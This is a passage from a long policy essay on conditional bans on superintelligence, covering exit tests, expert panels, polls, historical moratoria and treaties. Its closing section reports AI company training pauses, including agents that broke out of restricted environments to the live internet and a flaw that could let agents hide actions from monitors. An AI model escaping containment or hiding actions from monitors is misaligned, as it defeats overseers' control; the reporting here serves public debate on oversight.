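| A monitored global project | Yes | Treaty members | No, it concerns institutions | Only if rival powers cooperate |
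| A science of intelligence and safe design | Partly | International institutions | No pass mark | Perhaps, over decades |
| Slower development over about a decade | Yes | Governments | No, it concerns pace | Yes |
| Formal guarantees for useful systems | Yes | Expert council | Yes | Long and uncertain |
| No harmful output in adversarial tests | Yes | Expert council | Yes, and one has | Yes, for misuse |
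| Outputs explained by a complete set of features | Partly | Expert council | Once researchers agree on a measure | Active research, no clear finish |

Adversarial testing is the only condition in the table that could serve as a test now, provided a regulator set the number of hours. Tegmark's weighing of harms and benefits would become a test if a government decided how much of each harm to accept. Formal guarantees would become one if somebody wrote the specification and defined "significant" as a number. PauseAI's "provably safe" resembles a test because a proof is either valid or not, but it also needs a specification. PauseAI's demand for democratic control is an aspiration.

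"Justified confidence" and ControlAI's science of intelligence are also aspirations. The complete set of features is one too for now, although it could become a test if the research goes well. The 2025 statement is between an aspiration and a test, because people can measure opinion but nobody has said how much agreement would be enough. The global project and the decade of slower development are easy to observe, but neither is evidence that a system is safe.

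The conditions that are easiest to check tend to track the danger least closely. Finke expects this trade-off in general because progress in safety research or in society's ability to cope is hard to measure. He rates a fixed time limit high for verifiability and low for accuracy, meaning how well it tracks the real risk. He rates progress in preparedness, the category that includes all three technical tests, high for accuracy and medium for verifiability.

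Finke also considers letting governments relax a ban once the number of AI accidents falls far enough, which might seem to avoid the trade-off. One database, the AI Risk Repository, lists 370 incidents for 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. However, a low count during a ban is weak evidence about what would happen without one, and anyone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an incident on purpose.

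Both companies and opponents of AI could game other conditions too. Companies with billions at stake would work hard to meet the letter of any condition, whatever its purpose. A firm might train a model to resist exactly the attacks that the official testers used. Opponents of AI could demand one more test, or another year of the track record. When campaigners leave their conditions vague, companies have a harder time gaming them, but opponents can more easily add requirements.

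Companies already set conditions that a model must meet before they release it. Finke suggests that they build on these to work out which conditions would be sufficient. A company that published such a standard for a much more capable system would give campaigners something definite to accept or reject. If they rejected it, they would have to explain what was missing.

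## Who would decide that scientists agree and the public accepts?

Even an excellent company standard would not end the ban that the 2025 statement describes. The signatories want scientists to agree and the public to accept, but they name nobody to judge either. In the debate that Shapira hosted, Max Tegmark told Dean Ball that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". He wanted the statement to build political will so that policy specialists would then work out the wording. Those specialists would have to decide how to measure scientists' agreement and the public's acceptance, and some possible rules would make the ban permanent.

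### Which scientists, and how many of them?

A "broad scientific consensus" could mean agreement among everyone who publishes on AI, among AI safety specialists, or among scientists in general. People who expect AI to be dangerous are more likely to go into safety research, so a panel of safety specialists would probably start out more worried than the rest of the field. Staff at the leading companies know the strongest systems best, but many have a financial interest in them. Tegmark would exclude anyone with money at stake, which would remove an obvious bias but also much of the expertise.

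Company staff don't all lean the same way, though. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. But in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of American adults, 52% of respondents who worked in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. This figure deserves little weight, because these respondents must have been a small part of the sample and even more of them supported heavy regulation.

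A better source is the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, which Finke cites. In late 2023 they questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About 68% thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. These answers are three years old, and nobody had shown the researchers a safety case, but they do suggest that the field is far from agreement.

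Finke proposes a new survey that would ask experts in the United States and China what the risks are and which methods for reducing them look most promising. He expects contradictory answers and "no clear majority", but thinks views will converge as the risks become more apparent. If the experts come to agree that superintelligence is dangerous, the ban will stay.

Suppose a law put the question to a panel, and 15% of the members would object whatever the evidence. Some might believe that no evidence about a superintelligence could ever be good enough, while others might think it wrong to build one. At most 85% could then agree, so the ban could never end if the law required 90%. Even a requirement of 80% would mean persuading about 94% of the persuadable members. Legislators could therefore make a conditional ban permanent, perhaps without realising it, by setting the threshold too high.

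The result also depends on how the members are chosen. A panel of 20 cannot reach 90% agreement if more than two members would always object. If a lottery picked the panel from a large field in which 15% would always object, it would include two or fewer of them about 40% of the time. A government that appointed the members could ensure that the panel reached 90%, or that it never did.

A lower threshold is also risky, because at 80% the ban could end while a fifth of the panel expected a disaster. No one could tell from the vote count whether those members were stubborn or had noticed a flaw the others had missed.

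The panel also needs a question it can answer. Under the statement's wording, it would have to judge whether development "will be done safely and controllably". Two scientists who both put the risk of catastrophe at 1% could vote differently because only one thinks 1% is acceptable, and scientists have no special authority on what risk is acceptable. A legislature could instead set the acceptable risk itself and ask each member for an estimate, but it would then need a rule for combining the estimates. If 15% of the members put the risk at 90%, the average is at least 13.5%, even if everyone else says zero. The median, which is the middle estimate when they are ranked, could still be close to zero. With a limit of 1%, the same estimates would then keep the ban under a law that used the average but lift it under a law that used the median.

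### Would governments accept an expert verdict?

Finke considers an international agreement that leaves the decision to a council of experts. The council might forecast the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. A government could reject the council's answer because it had different concerns, such as giving more weight to mass unemployment. It could also agree with the council about the dangers but be more or less cautious. Governments would expect such disagreements, and Finke thinks some would be less willing to join an agreement that let a council overrule them.

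Finke expects both companies that want an exit condition met and others who want the ban kept to try to game it, so lobbyists would target the council too. The threshold affects which side has the easier task. If lifting the ban takes 90% of a 20-member panel, the companies have to win over 18 members, while opponents of AI need only three to keep it. If a simple majority is enough, the companies need 11 and their opponents need 10.

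### What have Americans told pollsters?

The Future of Life Institute released a poll with its statement. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" meant systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the statement's definition of superintelligence. They also read that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks.

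The Future of Life Institute's headline figure of 64% combines two answers. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. (The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.) Hardin's press release described the whole 64% as people who wanted to wait for scientific agreement, although nearly half of them had said "never". The institute was more careful in the highlights of its *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which mention both answers.

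The 5% who supposedly support the status quo are those who wanted development "as quickly as possible". Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. But Bryson Gillette counted 16% as "bought in", including people who would leave development to normal business processes. Tegmark's 95% therefore includes those people, about 11% of respondents, as well as people who were ambivalent or unsure.

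We can use these answers to work out what a rule on "strong public buy-in" would require. If scientists confirmed that superintelligence was safe, and the 34% who wanted confirmation then accepted it, they and the 16% who already accepted it would make up 50% of the public. Persuading all of the 16% who were ambivalent would raise support to 66%, just short of two-thirds. If the 30% who said "never" did not change their minds, support could not exceed 70%, and a law that required 75% would make the ban permanent. Some of them would probably reconsider, though, since they were answering a question about a machine that did not exist.

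People also supported policies that are hard to combine. In the same poll, 73% backed slow, heavily regulated development, and 64% backed an immediate pause on advanced AI until somebody proves it safe. Those figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% backed both.

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an American research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Asked to choose between no regulation and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, respondents preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. But they preferred mandatory safety standards to the same ban by 66% to 21%. That ban is closer to PauseAI's proposal than to the 2025 statement, because it would stop much more than superintelligence. In a separate question, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. True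 support may be lower, because people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding sentence when nobody offers them an alternative. Still, the public seems more willing to prohibit superintelligence than to stop at today's models.

Polls from the autumn of 2026 vary just as widely. Data for Progress found that 68% of likely voters supported the Sanders and Casar bill and 25% opposed it, Common Dreams reported. A few days later, Politico's pollsters asked 2,064 adults about a pause in general. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48% wanted one to reduce the risks, 31% wanted development to continue, and 22% didn't know. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarised the network's poll from the same week as showing that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that 58% of the 1,000 registered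 voters Bryson Gillette polled at the end of September opposed letting companies build AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything".

The public clearly does not accept an unrestricted race to superintelligence today. None of these results directly measures the second condition, which would require asking people whether they would accept superintelligence once scientists agreed that it was safe. Their answers might well be more favourable, because Americans say they want scientists involved. When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how anyone develops advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, national regulators a close second and technology companies fourth. But one person in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety.

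All of these polls are American, and the statement doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Finke points out that most countries have little data on the subject. If a treaty imposed the ban, its members would have to decide how to count acceptance. They could require each country's public to agree separately, which would let one reluctant country keep the ban in place for all of them, or they could add the votes together, which would give India and China the most influence.

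The result could also depend on when support is measured. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so if the threshold and true support were both 60%, one month's poll might show 58% and the next 62%. Opinion itself also changes. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). A referendum would settle the date and the count, but voters might use it to punish an unpopular government.

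### Would people be judging safety or jobs?

Americans care about jobs roughly as much as they care about human control of AI. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported in October that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Someone who believed that a superintelligence was perfectly safe might still reject it to keep their job.

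Ball described where this could lead well before the statement appeared, in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. He wrote it for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in 2024, while California was considering an AI safety bill that its governor later vetoed. Ball assumes that AI will threaten the incomes of influential groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators respond to political pressure.

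He then imagines a new agency meant to deal only with catastrophic risks. If no catastrophe comes, its staff have little to do and a budget to justify. Meanwhile, parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions want something done. The agency oversees the general-purpose models these parents use, so legislators turn to it for help. Its staff reread the companies' safety paperwork and decide that the assurances are not quite good enough. They sue, and the legislators reward the agency with more staff and wider powers.

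In the debate with Tegmark, Ball said that if the Supreme Court had to vote on whether a new model was likely to take over the world, he expected all nine justices to vote no. He would not support such a law, but it would not worry him. But he said a board that included union representatives, and considered jobs as well as danger, might block a model that was good for society. Tegmark agreed that this could happen. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Ball predicted that near-term economic and political interests would shape AI policy more than long-term risk.

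Ball's argument is strongest against a small body with a broad or easily stretched remit. A teachers' union might get a seat on a board or frighten a few legislators, but its members would cast a tiny share of the votes in a national referendum. A scientific panel that considered only the loss of human control would also be harder to misuse, although the agency in Ball's story starts with a remit nearly that narrow. One reader of the essay replied that having no agency might be worse, because politicians would pass new rules in a panic after the first big scandal, and those rules would probably be broader and subject to the same pressures.

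Ball and the signatories may disagree about what counts as misuse of the second condition. If a union blocks AI tutors that most parents want, it has overridden the public. But a superintelligence would outperform everyone at essentially all mental work, and a majority of voters might refuse it for that reason alone. Tegmark said that people from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders feared workers would end up dependent on handouts. For people with that fear, a public that rejected superintelligence to protect its livelihood would be using the condition as intended.

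### Does anyone have to ask the public?

The commenter under Mowshowitz's post doubted that any technology had ever met the statement's conditions, and was largely right about the second, strong public support. The makers of the first printing presses, cars and mobile phones did not wait for a majority to approve. Many people were alarmed by these inventions at first, and the public came to accept them by using them. If governments had required strong public support before anyone could build a car, people would have had to decide before they had any experience of driving.

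Ball thinks people who try to foresee the effects of a technology tend to overstate the harm because they forget that society adapts. He said that anyone shown the AI tools of 2025 five years earlier would have expected them to destroy the media and put all software engineers out of work. A public that has to decide in advance may therefore reject things it would later have been glad to have.

Governments have occasionally put a technology to a public vote. In 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. So the public may refuse something that its builders consider ready.

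Campaigners reply that developers owe people a say when everyone bears the risk. People who distrust mobile phones can choose not to buy one, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that had escaped human control. Tegmark argued in the debate that learning from mistakes worked well for fire and cars, but that some technologies are so powerful that one mistake is too many. He gave the example of hydrogen bombs, which no government lets people buy. In Hardin's press release, Anthony Aguirre complained that nobody building these systems had been "asking humanity if this is OK". Sanders likewise told a Washington forum that the public had "virtually no input" into AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

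This is a good reason to ask people, but it doesn't settle how many of them must say yes. A patient can accept the risk of an operation for herself, but a majority of voters would also be accepting a risk for the minority. If everyone at risk had a veto, a single refusal would keep the ban in force forever. Campaigners who would accept a majority vote must therefore think it is sometimes fair to expose unwilling people to a small risk. That is easier to defend if scientists have already agreed that the risk is small, which is a reason to seek scientific agreement before asking the public.

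Some people would die during the ban from diseases that a safe superintelligence might have cured, and some of them would gladly have taken the risk of building it. Ball also reminded Tegmark that America's founders distrusted "raw democratic impulse" and set up deliberative bodies to balance it. A vote in an elected legislature would fit that tradition better than an opinion poll, and it would give people harmed by the delay representatives to argue their case.

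If developers owe the public a say, then a refusal has to count, even if it keeps the ban in force permanently. It would be unfair to call that a ban in disguise, because the signatories included the public's right to refuse in their one-sentence statement.

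## Do bans that are meant to be temporary end?

The charge of drift is that a ban could continue even after scientists and the public were satisfied, because nobody with the power to lift it had enough reason to. Unlike a public refusal of superintelligence, this could happen without anyone deciding on it.

In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, Matthew Barnett made the fullest case that a pause could have no clear end. He thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed expiry date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. The range is wide, and he didn't calculate it from anything. He also didn't claim that the restrictions would last forever, only that nobody could say when they would end.

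### How could a pause outlast its purpose?

Barnett thought an indefinite ban could come about in three ways. Governments might ban advanced AI openly, as many have banned human cloning. They might keep extending a pause that they had meant to be short. Or they might regulate so strictly that building advanced AI was legal but impossible in practice. He compared the third to American nuclear power, which has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements. The second and third are forms of drift, unlike an open ban, where everyone can see what the government has decided.

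Barnett expected extension to be the default for two reasons. The first is that a pause soon attracts supporters who have little interest in AI safety, such as people who fear for their jobs or like things as they are. They could take over a pause that safety campaigners had started, and the campaigners would have no way to stop them. The second is that an AI system might hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. He saw no way to strictly prove a new system safe, didn't expect companies to manage it in six months, and doubted that they could in decades. When the pause came up for renewal, officials would know little more than they had at the start, and most would extend it to be safe.

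The second reason depends on what officials require. If they want proof, Barnett is probably right that they will keep extending the pause. If they would accept a low estimated risk, they might have something new to consider each time. The first reason doesn't depend on the standard, because a union protecting its members' jobs has no reason to care whether the safety evidence is good.

A ban could become harder to lift the longer it lasts, because hardware keeps improving. Nora Belrose pointed out that most proposals in 2023 would have stopped the training of stronger models but left chipmakers free to improve their chips. If the computation that a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Developers who could suddenly use all of that computation might make a large and dangerous leap, which researchers call a hardware overhang. Barnett expected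 officials to foresee the leap and hesitate to lift the ban. Each further year of waiting would make the leap larger and give them more reason to hesitate.

Governments could avoid a leap by raising the limit slowly, though Belrose doubted they would be that careful. PauseAI also supports pausing relevant hardware improvements. That would make the leap smaller but would be harder to pass into law, because the same chips go into games consoles and scientific computers.

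PauseAI accepts that a pause could last too long and leave humanity to face other dangers without AI's help. Its remedy is to state clearly when development should resume. This helps if people are confused about the goal, but Barnett was worried about people who understand the goal and don't share it. PauseAI also warns its supporters to expect a political compromise, because lobbying has "vaguely directional effects, rather than precise effects". So it can't promise that the final law would use its condition for ending the pause.

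David Manheim, who wanted a moratorium, accepted part of Barnett's argument. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, blogger Scott Alexander's review of the debate, quotes Manheim's conclusions. Barnett had mostly convinced him that restrictions could delay advanced AI by a decade, but he did not believe that "a policy which was agreed to be irrelevant would remain in place indefinitely". That is reasonable, but it doesn't cover Barnett's scenario, in which people don't agree that the ban is irrelevant because some of them have found a new use for it.

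### Or would the pause collapse first?

Many critics have the opposite worry, that a pause would collapse before it did any good. Barnett also took this seriously, and compared AI to tax havens, which survive although most governments would like to close them, because a small country can gain so much by being one. A country that broke an AI pause might gain far more.

The cost of cheating would also fall. Barnett imagined an international ban that raised the cost of making computer hardware by 1,000%, to 11 times its original level. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. It takes about three and a half halvings to cancel an 11-fold increase, so falling prices would have offset the ban in seven to ten years. Better algorithms would shorten that time, and they are harder to control than chips because a researcher can think of one anywhere. Barnett concluded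 that nobody could sustain a pause for more than a few decades without something like a global police state.

Belrose fears permanent tyranny because a government strong enough to stop everyone on Earth from training a powerful model would be hard to remove. Barnett added that the damage could outlast the government. For example, more than thirty years after reunification, eastern Germans are still more likely than western Germans to vote for socialist parties.

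Alexander called it "silly to worry about world dictatorships here". He argued that global treaties usually fail because governments don't sign them or because they don't work, and he expected people to stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops. Most participants in the debate agreed with him that any pause would be temporary. He still worried about a permanent ban because, although he put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, he thought a world that never built AI had a better than even chance of catastrophe or steep decline within a century.

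He also offered a counterexample to his own argument. He wrote that people a hundred years ago would have been surprised to learn that California could effectively ban building houses, and would have assumed that this needed a police state. "Ban" is an exaggeration, since California still builds around 100,000 houses a year, but ordinary planning rules and neighbours' objections have kept construction far below demand for decades. Nobody designed this as a ban or needed informers to enforce it. If an AI pause drifted into permanence, it would more likely look like this than like a world government.

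Belrose thought a realistic pause would cover only some countries and would risk ending too soon. The researchers who cared least about safety would join laboratories elsewhere, perhaps working remotely, and illegal laboratories inside the paused countries would rent computers abroad. Once the other countries began to catch up, politicians would come under pressure to lift the pause quickly, whatever the state of safety research.

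A ban could stay in force for decades in the countries that took it seriously while others built what it prohibited. Carlsmith points to a reason this might happen even with a well-run international halt. Stopping everyone, which he calls "red-lighting", is easier to design than a system for approving the next step, or "green-lighting". Governments may be tempted to settle for the halt and leave approvals for later. If the halt then starts to fail, they will need, within a few years, a way to approve safe development, and they won't have one.

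### How long is "temporary"?

Suppose a ban has the same chance, q, of ending each year. The chance that it is still standing after n years is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 5%, the chance that the ban stands after 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and the average ban lasts 20 years. If q is 20%, the chance is about 1% and the average is five years. Under this assumption, both bans are certain to end eventually, so two people can agree that a pause is temporary but expect it to last for very different lengths of time.

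With drift, q, the chance that the ban ends in a given year, falls as the ban gets older. Researchers move to other fields, the companies that wanted to build go bankrupt, and voters get used to the rule. If q starts at 20% and shrinks by a quarter every year, the ban has about a 43% chance of never ending. A ban whose q stays at 20% is just as likely to end in the first year, but it almost always ends within 20 years.

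Long-lasting bans can be hard to lift even if bans don't become more entrenched with age, because the bans that are easier to lift tend to end sooner. Imagine 100 bans, half of which have a steady 5% chance of ending each year and half a steady 20%. After ten years about 35 are left, and about 30 of those are from the 5% group. An observer who looked only at the survivors might conclude that bans become harder to lift over time, even though no ban's chance of ending had changed. The great age of a famous moratorium is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary one would become entrenched.

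### What happened to earlier moratoria?

The table lists seven bans presented as temporary or conditional. Barnett mentioned four of them: the bans on recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and genetic tests, and the German reactor shutdown.

| Ban | What would end it | Who decided | Dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, worldwide and voluntary | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Scientists, at a conference | July 1974 to February 1975 | Ended, with containment rules |
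| US funding for some gain-of-function research | A new government policy | White House and health department | October 2014 to December 2017 | Ended, with a new review process |
| 23andMe's genetic health reports in the US | Regulator's authorisation of each kind of test | Food and Drug Administration | From November 2013 | First test authorised in February 2015 |
| New nuclear plants in California | A demonstrated, federally approved way to dispose of high-level waste | State energy commission; either house could overrule it | From 1976 | Condition unmet after 50 years |
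| Sulfide mining in Wisconsin | Examples of mines that had not polluted | State natural resources department | 1998 to 2018 | Repealed with no permit granted |
| Commercial whaling | A scientific assessment by 1990, then a new vote | International Whaling Commission, by a three-quarters majority | From the 1985/86 season | Outlasted the assessment |
| Germany's oldest nuclear reactors | The end of a three-month review | Federal government, then parliament | March to June 2011 | Made permanent by law |

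In a July 1974 letter, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. The experiments might have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or put genes from tumour viruses into them. They could resume once scientists either had evaluated the hazards better or had adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year.

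In July 1974, a group of scientists called for a pause on some recombinant DNA experiments until the hazards were better evaluated or until there were adequate ways to keep the molecules from spreading. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They still didn't know whether the experiments were harmless, but they agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous ones and let the rest go ahead with precautions matched to the estimated danger, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health turned this into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years. If the pause could have ended only when the hazards were better evaluated, scientists would have had to wait much longer.

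In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months, and then extended the ban. It also appointed a panel of residents to study the question. The panel recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed in February 1977. So a temporary ban can end even after it has been extended, and in this case ordinary people accepted a frightening technology after they had time to study it.

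The gain-of-function research at issue here makes a virus more dangerous or more contagious in order to study it. The US government stopped funding new work of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014. The pause would last until officials had completed a broad review and adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health made exceptions for 10 of the 21 projects it had initially halted. Officials could meet the condition without anyone showing that the research was safe, and critics never accepted that it was. In May 2025, President Trump suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again while officials wrote another policy.

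The case of the genetic tests is smaller but closer to what campaigners want from AI companies. In November 2013 the Food and Drug Administration told 23andMe, which sold DNA tests by post, to stop marketing its health reports until it had authorisation. The company had to show that its results were accurate and that customers could understand them. Fifteen months later the regulator authorised one test, for carriers of a rare disease called Bloom syndrome, and in 2017 it authorised reports on the risk of ten conditions. 23andMe ended the ban one product at a time by supplying evidence. It could do so because methods for checking a genetic test's accuracy already existed, but no one knows how to check a superintelligence's aims.

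### The bans that stayed

California's legislature passed its nuclear law in June 1976, days before a referendum on much harsher restrictions, which voters rejected by about two to one. Under the law, the state could not approve a new nuclear plant until its energy commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated way to dispose of high-level waste. In 1978 the commission found that there was none.

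California's condition for allowing new nuclear plants, a federally approved way to dispose of their waste, was sincere and could have been met. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the disposal site, but Nevada fought the plan for decades and the Obama administration abandoned it. Good geological work was not enough to meet the condition, because it also depended on a federal decision that Californian utilities did not control. Several other states passed similar laws. Wisconsin repealed its law in 2016 and West Virginia did so in 2022, both without waiting for a disposal site.

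Wisconsin's mining law, known as "prove it first", had the most precise condition in the table. It covered the mining of sulfide ores, which contain metals such as copper and zinc and leave waste rock that can turn rainwater into acid. To get a permit, a company had to point to one such mine in the United States or Canada that had operated for ten years without polluting the water, and to one that had been closed for ten years without doing so. Both supporters and opponents called the law the mining moratorium, and no company got a permit under it. The politics later changed, though the evidence about mines did not, and in December 2017 Governor Scott Walker signed a repeal that took effect the next July.

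A critic of AI campaigners could fairly cite this law as a ban presented as a test. It is a weaker example of a ban that can't be lifted, because legislators repealed it within twenty years, as soon as the majority wanted mines.

The whaling moratorium is the example that best supports Barnett. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits at zero. It promised to keep the decision under review "based upon the best scientific advice", to complete an assessment of whale stocks by 1990, and to consider other limits then. Its scientists developed a cautious formula for calculating how many whales a country could take without endangering a stock, and unanimously recommended it.

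The commission declined to adopt the formula in 1993, and the chairman of its scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. A year later the members accepted the formula in principle but required an inspection system before anyone could use it. Negotiations over inspections failed in 2006. By then many members opposed whaling because they thought it cruel, so estimates of whale numbers were irrelevant to them. Lifting the ban takes three-quarters of the votes, so slightly more than a quarter of the members can keep it in place indefinitely.

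Three countries have resumed commercial whaling despite the International Whaling Commission's moratorium. Norway had lodged a formal objection, so the moratorium never bound it, and it resumed in 1993. Iceland resumed in 2006. Japan left the commission in 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day. Even so, far fewer whales are killed now than before the moratorium.

The countries that agreed in 1982 to pause whaling for scientific study did not get what they had agreed to. It may be wrong to call this a failure, since the opponents of whaling argued openly for their position and won votes, and many people think they were right. Something similar could happen with superintelligence if scientists were one day satisfied but a minority of governments had meanwhile decided that nobody should build it at all.

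### Does a longer ban always mean drift?

Barnett's German example is less clear than it looks. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down for three months, but they never reopened. Barnett saw this as a temporary measure that became part of a wider plan to abandon nuclear power.

But Germany's plan to phase out nuclear power was older than the moratorium. An earlier government had written a phase-out into law in 2002, and Merkel's coalition had postponed it only a few months before Fukushima. During the three-month moratorium, a technical commission reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against flooding and loss of power, while an ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. The moratorium ended on time, and parliament voted by 513 to 79 to replace it with a permanent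 phase-out. The favourable technical report made little difference, which should worry supporters of a fixed-term AI pause.

In 1997, California banned human reproductive cloning for five years and asked a committee of experts to study it. The committee recommended a ban, and in 2002 the legislature made the ban permanent. The review worked, and it led to a decision against the technology. If every pause that becomes a permanent ban is counted as a failure to end a temporary one, then only pauses that end in approval can count as successes, which makes the review pointless.

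Another of Barnett's examples supports the critics who expect pauses to collapse. He listed the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 among the pauses that governments later made permanent, because a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. But the moratorium broke down first. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed within weeks, and the Soviets exploded the largest bomb in history that October. The treaty was a new agreement, reached after two more years of testing and the Cuban missile crisis.

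A ban with an expiry date may not end either. Since late 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically edited embryo. The ban is part of an annual spending law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done repeatedly with little debate. Keeping one paragraph in a long bill is easy, and removing it would start an argument.

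### Do treaties say when they end?

Campaigners want an international treaty, so treaties are the closest precedent in legal form. Finke examined agreements on nuclear arms, warships, missile defence, biological weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none includes criteria for ending the whole treaty. Instead, they set a duration or a procedure for dissatisfied members to leave.

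Three arms control treaties included ways to end them, but none ended because somebody had found that the danger was over. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, was to last 15 years, with an option to extend it. The treaty that banned most defences against long-range missiles had no time limit, but either side could withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships until at least the end of 1936, and any member could end it by giving two years' notice, as Japan did in 1934.

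The Non-Proliferation Treaty did, in a sense, drift from temporary to permanent. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, after which its members had to decide what to do next, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Few people regret this apart from critics of the nuclear-armed countries, since the danger had not passed. Finke notes that North Korea withdrew in 2003 but that many members do not recognise the withdrawal, so they still consider it bound by the treaty even though it has built nuclear weapons.

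Finke's finding gives some support to both sides. A treaty on superintelligence with a real exit condition would be new, which makes it harder to believe that governments would honour it. But the lack of such conditions has rarely kept a powerful country in a treaty, because withdrawal clauses let it leave whether or not the danger has passed. The usual risk with these treaties is therefore that they end too early. Most of them also cover weapons that hardly anyone hopes to see in general use, so the negotiators had little reason to set conditions for lifting the ban.

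### What has AI's own record been?

No government has yet imposed a pause on frontier AI, but two companies paused some of their own work in 2026. OpenAI first did so in the summer, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run ten days later.

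OpenAI stopped training its newest models again in September. This time it set a loose condition for resuming, which was that it had to be confident it had additional safeguards in place. It also expected to need more pauses as the technology developed, according to the Norwegian news report *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* in Teknisk Ukeblad.

That pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training after 11 days by its own count, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses. It did not find a way out that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

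So the pause led to work being done, but OpenAI both set the condition for restarting and decided that it had met it, and it announced the restart only on 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had just published further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches themselves.

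Anthropic's pause is still running. The company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment before continuing. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

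A company that pauses its own AI development loses ground to its rivals every week. The people who decide when to restart bear that loss, so they are tempted to restart too soon, which explains why nobody claims that these pauses become permanent. In February 2026, Anthropic gave in to a related pressure before any pause had begun. It rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed a pledge, made less than three years earlier, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

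Nine months later Anthropic delayed a model although no pledge required it to, and its shares rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement. The essay announcing the delay also covered much else, so investors may have liked something other than the delay. Whether the company had a written promise in place was a poor guide to what it would do.

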